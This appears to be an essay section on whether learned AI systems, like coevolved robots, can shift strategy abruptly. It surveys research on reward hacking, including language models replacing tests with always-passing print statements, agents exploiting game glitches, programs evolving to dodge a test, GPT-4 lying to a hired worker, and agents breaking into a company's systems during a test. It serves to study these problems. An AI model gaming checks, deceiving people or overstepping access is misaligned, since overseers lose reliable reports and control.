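A playbook makes an abrupt change easy, because one new note can switch the agent to a completely different approach in the next game, with no intermediate versions. Another seeker made a much smaller change. After a jump from the ramp fell short, it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again, which is lifetime adaptation within one strategy.

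Playbooks also weaken the parallel with the robots. When runners replace hiders in a robot population, mutation may have to produce hiding again. An agent with a playbook can keep its notes on an old strategy and return to that strategy as soon as it seems useful. If such agents do cycle between strategies, the delays could be much shorter.

MirroS tried the same procedure on tasks without an opponent. In one, an agent had to move rocks with a loader and then park it. Its scores over four rounds were 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100. Each round had only one attempt, so luck may account for much of the variation. Still, the example shows that when an agent rewrites its own instructions, its score can change suddenly even without a changing opponent.

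### Programs that language models write

Language models can also write the policies of competing agents. Kumar and colleagues describe one such method, Foundation Model Self-Play, which Dharna, Lu and Clune proposed in 2025. One of its games pits a pursuer against an evader in two dimensions. The design resembles the robot contest, but a language model can rewrite an entire program at once, so a new pursuer need not share any part of its method with the old one. Sudden changes are therefore possible, but cycling would still depend on which strategies beat which and on the choice of opponents.

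Digital Red Queen, Kumar and colleagues' own method, gives more direct evidence about those two conditions. It uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve Core War programs that compete against past champions. In each round, the search groups programs into many types by how much of the simulated computer's memory they use and how many parallel processes they start, then keeps the best program of each type.

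Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists could beat or draw with 96.3% of the human-written programs, while a single specialist managed only about 28%. As with the robots, a strategy that worked well against one opponent often worked poorly against others.

They then ran the method for many rounds from 96 different starting programs, varying how many past champions each new program had to face. To measure cycling, they counted groups of three champions in which each beat one and lost to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors. Facing all past champions led to 77% fewer such groups than facing only the latest one. This supports the parallel with robots, since a hall of fame had also helped them avoid losing to older strategies.

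However, such a circle does not mean that a run returned to an old strategy. Even when each new program faced only the latest champion, success against 317 human-written opponents rose over the rounds. This is consistent with Balduzzi and colleagues' theory, in which a game can have a large cyclic part and still let agents raise their ratings. The 1998 robots made no such progress on average, although they had faced ten recent champions.

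Kumar and colleagues also compared the runs, describing each program's behaviour by its results against each human-written opponent, and its code by a set of numbers that a language model derives from the text. Over the rounds, behaviour became more alike across the runs, while the code stayed just as varied. Similarly, the champion robots that returned to an old strategy did not return to the same genotype.

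Convergence toward a general-purpose behaviour is the opposite of cycling, but the effect was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. On the researchers' fitted curve, complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed less from one round to the next as a run went on, partly because the list of champions was growing. The robots' best run did not settle down in a comparable way, and strategies were still changing at generation 98.

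One result suggests that written programs may be easier to foresee than evolved networks. A linear formula used numbers describing a Core War program's code to predict how many human-written opponents the program would beat or draw with. It accounted for about 46% of the variation among programs it had not been fitted to. This is useful because small changes in the code can completely change the outcome of a contest. But the formula predicts only overall success, and two programs with the same predicted success may use different strategies.

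## What the evolutionary record supports about learned systems

The evolved robots changed strategy within a few generations under a constant score. Players trained by reinforcement learning also replaced one strategy with another in hide-and-seek, though perhaps more slowly. We can't simply extend these results to a system that writes software or answers questions, because it may have no opponent at all. But the earlier argument about the robots' fitness function has a more general version, with four premises:

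1. Training rewards outcomes, whatever means produce them.
2. Several means can earn the reward, and some are only a small change apart.
3. Which of them prevails depends on conditions that the objective leaves out.
4. Those conditions change during training or use.

As with the robots, the first three premises imply that the objective alone does not determine behaviour. Adding the fourth makes it likely that behaviour will change at some point, but not that it will change abruptly. An abrupt change requires that a small shift in conditions can change which strategy scores highest, and that training then spreads the new best strategy quickly. The robot experiments met both conditions. Changing a few opponents could reverse the ranking of hiding and running, and each selected robot left five copies. Whether another system meets these conditions has to be shown separately.

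### Rewards for outcomes

Some language models are trained with rewards that depend almost entirely on the outcome. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models to solve programming problems. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test, regardless of how it passed.

The first premise, that training scores only the result, is false for pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word of human text. Pretraining scores the model's prediction of every word. The premise applies to the reinforcement learning that often follows.

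Designers may also reward intermediate steps, but a system may reach those in unintended ways too. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents succeed so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game's running score, which also rises when they kill monsters or collect gold. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

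A human judge can be misled too. In one experiment, people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the score's designer did not intend.

### An oscillator that became a radio

Researchers who work with artificial evolution have long exchanged stories like these. Joel Lehman and colleagues gathered and checked many of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which they believed to be the first such collection. In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel that also covers other kinds of machine learning. It contains 26 accounts, 16 of them told for the first time by the researchers involved.

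One case in the sequel is a circuit that Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times per second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell therefore used only ten transistors and a board of electronic switches that could connect them in any combination. Each genotype determined the switch settings, and a computer measured the output of the physical circuit.

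The fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency measurements, and k is a constant. At 60 Hz or below, only a counts. The second part is largest for a steady signal at the target frequency. A signal that averages 25,000 Hz but varies between 24,000 and 26,000 Hz still reaches 92% of that maximum.

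Layzell had first tried rewarding only oscillation, but a random network of transistors hardly ever oscillates, so there was nothing to select. To get evolution started, he added a reward for output strength, which a circuit could earn even by producing noise.

Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits with high scores did not oscillate steadily. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the signals stayed stable for the two milliseconds each measurement took.

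The parts and the fitness function were the same throughout, so they cannot explain why evolution produced oscillators in some cases and receivers in others. The receivers also depended on the computers in the laboratory, which were not part of the fitness function. The receivers would probably have scored much lower if the computers had been switched off.

It is less clear whether radio reception appeared suddenly. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird as saying there was probably "one sudden key mutation". This is a second-hand quotation of a guess, with no record of the mutations.

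### What a collection of surprises leaves out

Accounts like this show that a behaviour can occur, but not how often it does. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts because they were surprising, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing surprising happened. The behaviours could be rare accidents, or there could be thousands more that nobody wrote down.

To estimate a rate, researchers must also count the systems that behave as intended. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test in which eight language models could exploit their reward, and only two learned to do so. The research group EleutherAI built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, and found reward hacking harder to produce than expected. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the group reports that Qwen models learned to exploit the problems very slowly unless they were instructed to look for exploits.

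These rates can change a great deal with a model's earlier training, so a single rate for all learned systems would mean little. In a second experiment, *Countdown-Code* took models that had not learned the exploit and trained them on about 15,600 examples before reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of these examples, fewer than 200, demonstrated the exploit. The models still hardly used it when reinforcement learning began, but several were using it within 100 steps, and two peaked at rates of 80 to 90%. Llama 3.1 8B stayed close to zero throughout.

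### What the objective does not mention

The boat-racing game CoastRunners is a well-known example of how behaviour depends on the surroundings. OpenAI researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It never finished the race, but scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues argue that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different positions or there had been no lagoon. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from how the agent earned its points.

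The evidence from Minecraft is stronger because it includes a comparison. OpenAI researchers first trained a network to imitate videos of people playing the game, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for obtaining certain items. A glitch let players make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted this as success. A network that had imitated a broad range of play learned to use the glitch. It never made a working crafting table, so it could not go on to make a pickaxe. This did not happen with a network that had imitated only the first few minutes of play.

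Both networks had the same reward and played the same game, but their earlier training differed. The researchers suggest that the second network was more likely to craft tables and simple tools properly because people make them so consistently in the opening minutes.

### What pretraining changes

The robots evolved from random controllers, while a language model has already learned from a vast amount of human text. Pretraining could therefore narrow the model's behaviour to things that a person might do, which is an objection to any comparison with the robots. The Minecraft result bears on this objection.

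*Countdown-Code* gives this some support, since six of its eight models did not learn to exploit the reward through reinforcement learning alone. But the network that used the Minecraft glitch had also learned from people, and an accident at OpenAI shows how a language model can acquire behaviour that no person would choose.

A team that included Paul Christiano was training a GPT language model to write positive text. The reward came from a second network, called a reward model, which had learned from human ratings to predict how positive a text was. According to Dharna and colleagues, the language model began to steer stories towards a wedding party with every prompt the observers tried, although they used only prompts from fiction. The change of subject usually made sense within the story, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about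 a wedding party.

Christiano's explanation is that a weak predictor of sentiment was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Training favours whichever ending the predictor scores highest. If a wedding scored 0.95 and a reunion or a promotion scored 0.90, training would favour the wedding even if people enjoyed all three equally. If the predictor had been a little more confident about birthdays, the stories might all have ended with birthday parties.

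After pretraining, the model had many ways to write a happy story, and reinforcement learning reduced them to one, weddings. Nobody had listed weddings as a likely result, and nobody would have guessed them from the instruction to be positive. Dharna and colleagues do not report how quickly the model settled on weddings, so the case supports the claim that learned systems can behave unexpectedly, but not the claim that their behaviour can change abruptly.

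Knowledge from pretraining may even help an agent find an exploit. In another NetHack experiment, researchers used a language model's judgements of progress to reward an agent as it searched for the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts, far more than expected. But it had stayed on the first level and eaten a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. When a monster looked like the Oracle, the reward function counted the search as a success. Earlier methods had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that their agent did because it explored more effectively and reached rarer parts of the game.

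Some models exploit a score without any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes tests in small grid-like worlds, each with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Advanced language models regularly earned a high visible reward while doing poorly on the hidden objective. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task. So pretraining narrows behaviour, but not reliably to what the designer intended.

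### How abruptly reward hacking begins

The experiment by Wu and Tang comes closest to showing a strategy shift in a language model that has no opponent. They gave Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2, with about four and three billion parameters (adjustable values), permission to rewrite the tests that checked their programs. The instructions never suggested doing so. Both models went through three phases:

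| Training steps | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 10 | Rewriting the tests, but with checks that the model's own program failed |
| About 10 to 25 | Trying to solve the problems properly |
| From about 25 | Replacing the tests with print statements that always passed |

The reward rule stayed the same, and both models followed this pattern in all five runs with different random seeds. They returned to rewriting tests but used a new method, a little like the robot prey that returned to a different form of waiting.

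Wu and Tang suspected that the models stopped solving problems honestly because doing so earned too little reward. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them properly and never went back to rewriting tests, but Llama 3.2, which solved fewer of them, did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could influence each update of the network. The lower the limit, the sooner the models switched to rewriting tests.

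The cause therefore resembles that of the robots' reversal between hiding and running, although a robot's best strategy depended on its opponents, while here it depended on the model's own skill and the difficulty of the problems. Wu and Tang also suggest that the models learned what an acceptable program looks like during the honest phase and that this improved their later exploit, but they did not test this separately. They supplied the loophole themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a switch would occur in ordinary training.

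In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied what determines the timing by recording 325 training runs with two Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt said a function called run_tests() would check the program but did not show the function, so a model could write its own lenient version. In the others, the prompt showed a few example tests, so a program could store the expected answers.

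They define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled programs exploit the loophole. A model that used the loophole more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the size of the updates all affected the timing. Chance also affected it, since repeated runs with identical settings reached the onset at different steps.

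Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues, from the company's experience with reinforcement learning, that reward hacking arises partly from how training unfolds and not just from badly written rewards.

### Why small steps can still produce a fast change

Small training steps can add up to a fast change, as the arithmetic for hide-and-seek showed. When the change becomes visible depends partly on how rare the behaviour is at the start. Suppose each training step multiplies the odds that a program uses an exploit by 1.2, where the odds are the share of programs that use it divided by the share that do not.

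| Share using the exploit at the start | Steps to reach 10% | Further steps to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 38 | about 24 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 64 | about 24 |

In the rarer case, someone who checked 100 programs at every step would probably find no exploit in the first 30 steps. The exploit would later spread from a small minority of programs to nearly all of them in 24 steps.

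The table also suggests why the starting rate may be a poor guide to when the shift begins. Making the exploit a hundred times rarer delays the takeover by only about 25 steps. If the odds grew by 10% per step instead of 20%, all the times would nearly double. Real growth is less regular. In Wu and Tang's experiment, for example, honest solutions temporarily returned.

In other cases, the change is slower. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained on scores from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The researchers added known biases to the scoring and compared the resulting reward with an unbiased one. They looked for the onset of exploitation, the point at which the two rewards diverged and the model showed the behaviour that the bias favoured. Because exploitation grew gradually, they reported a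 range of training steps as well as a single best estimate. The timing also varied substantially from one bias to another.

One possible reason for the difference is that some rewards increase gradually and others are all-or-nothing. A rubric can give a slightly more biased answer a slightly higher score, so training can increase the bias gradually. But a program that passes almost all the tests gets the same reward as one that passes none. Whether learned systems change abruptly may therefore depend a good deal on how their designers score them.

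### Jumps that come from the measure

Some abrupt changes may exist only in the measurements. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 to claims that language models suddenly gain new abilities as they get larger. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement in parts of the answer may appear as a jump in the score. Similarly, counting only captures would hide the steady improvement of the robot predator that narrowed its miss by a centimetre per generation before touching its prey.

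The objection also applies to the onset of reward hacking. If onset is the point where the share of reward hacking passes 50%, a rise from 49% to 51% counts the same as a jump from 5% to 95%. Telling them apart requires looking at the share at every step, not just the date of onset.

But a better measure does not always remove the jump. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the models first wrote checks that their own programs failed and later wrote print statements that always passed. These are different methods, however they are scored. If the reward is all-or-nothing, training responds to the jump too. The jump may also matter to users, since someone who needs a working program gains little from one that is nearly correct.

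### From 32 values to several billion

The prey's controller had 22 evolved values and the predator's had 32. A language model with four billion parameters has more than a hundred million times as many. A larger network may be able to hold several strategies and choose between them, without losing one to gain another. The robot experiments are some reason to expect this, because prey with better senses could improve without falling into a cycle.

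We therefore can't use how often the robots changed strategy to predict how often a language model will. But greater size does not remove the conditions that the general argument needs. A larger network can also produce more kinds of behaviour, including more unforeseen ways to earn a reward. Unintended ways to score well have appeared in both circuits with ten transistors and language models with billions of parameters.

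Most of the support for the argument about learned systems comes from experiments on those systems. The experiments with evolved robots add a case simple enough for researchers to see why one strategy beat another and to confirm that behaviour can change abruptly while the score stays the same.

### Fixed weights in changing surroundings

Companies usually stop changing a model's parameters before they release it. A model with fixed parameters cannot undergo the kind of strategy shift described for the robots, which requires a population to change over generations. The closest equivalent is replacing one version of a model with the next.

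A fixed system can still change its behaviour abruptly if its surroundings change. Robots with conditional controllers did this when a predator came within range of their sensors. Some of Bird and Layzell's evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, although their parts and connections had not changed. When the researchers set the switches again in the original order, the oscillators worked with or without the soldering iron.

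An evolved circuit that worked only while a soldering iron was plugged in could have passed any number of tests in a laboratory where the iron stayed plugged in. Another worked only while an oscilloscope was measuring it, because the instrument used to test it formed part of an electrical path that the circuit needed.

Opponents can also change while a system stays fixed. Nolfi and Floreano evolved specialists that could beat nearly every champion robot they faced. Researchers have found a similar weakness in Go programs that play better than any human. Opponents trained against one fixed program learned to beat it, although they were weak players in general. Defences have stopped known attacks of this kind, but newly trained opponents have still found ways to win.

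The surroundings of systems that can act on the internet are much harder to list in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated the incident.

### Unlisted behaviour and unknown timing

An observer of the robots could fail to predict when a known strategy would return, which one would come next, or that a new one would appear. Recent work on language models has made the most progress on predicting timing.

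Deng and colleagues built a simulator that forecasts the onset of reward hacking without training the model in question. For each programming problem, it keeps the probabilities that the model will solve it properly, exploit the loophole or do something else. It then repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a set of attempts at random from these probabilities.
2. Raise or lower the probabilities according to which attempts would earn a reward.
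3. Adjust the probabilities for other problems too, because an exploit learned on one problem may spread to others.

The researchers estimated the strength of these effects from ten real runs with the smaller Qwen3 model. They then simulated 100 runs for each of eight new training plans for the larger model. The median onset in the simulations differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a plan to predict five others gave an average error of 23.5%. The simulator was also more accurate at ranking the plans by how soon reward hacking would take over.

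Deng and colleagues used the forecasts to choose four new orders for the problems. In real training, the exploit appeared nearly twice as late with these orders as with four standard ones. Putting easy problems first made it appear earlier, possibly because this leaves the hard problems grouped at the end, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with the exploit.

This weakens any claim that the timing of a change is inherently unpredictable. The time of onset still varies by chance from run to run, but its typical value and spread can be measured. The same may be true of the robots. Someone who had counted how often mutations turned hiders into runners could have estimated how long a shift would usually take.

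The simulator works only for loopholes that the researchers already know. They had to observe each exploit in earlier runs and write a detector for it, and the new training plans used the same problems. If a model found a third kind of exploit that the detectors missed, the program would probably count it as "something else", and the forecast would give no warning.

If a system can earn a reward in several ways and nobody can list them all, a clean test record does not rule out ways that the tests missed. The system may never find one, and the result may be harmless if it does. Dharna and colleagues include the case of the physicist Mario Krenn, whose program searched for arrangements of optical equipment. He expected it to produce quantum states of at most nine dimensions, but it found one with ten. The program had rediscovered a technique that Krenn did not know, and his team developed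 the technique into a new line of research.

### Why the record does not show an intention to deceive

Some of these behaviours look like deception. The robot hand appeared to grasp an object when it did not, and evolved programs have behaved differently in tests. In a 2001 study that Dharna and colleagues recount, Claus Wilke and colleagues tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. They tested each mutant in a separate environment and discarded it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to avoid being discarded by not copying when they received the inputs typical of the test.

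Selection is enough to explain this. A mutant that happened to stop in response to those inputs survived the test, while equally fast mutants that kept copying did not. None of the programs needed to represent a tester or its beliefs. Similarly, the robot hand only had to repeat movements that people had rated highly.

Wu and Tang looked for something like intention in their two language models. They compared the models' internal activity for pairs of sentences that differed in one idea, such as taking a shortcut, deceiving an evaluator or knowing that an evaluator would check the work. They then measured how strongly each idea's pattern appeared while the models wrote programs. The shortcut pattern rose along with the rewriting of tests, while the other two were linked to the rewriting more weakly and less consistently. Wu and Tang suggest that the models represented the exploit mainly as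 an easy way to a reward. A correlation in two small models does not rule out deception in others.

A safety test of GPT-4 provides more direct evidence of deception. The model needed a person to solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The researchers had suggested hiring a worker, supplied the account and passed on the messages, but the model came up with the lie itself. That conclusion rests on the model's written reasoning, and the evolved robots have no equivalent record.
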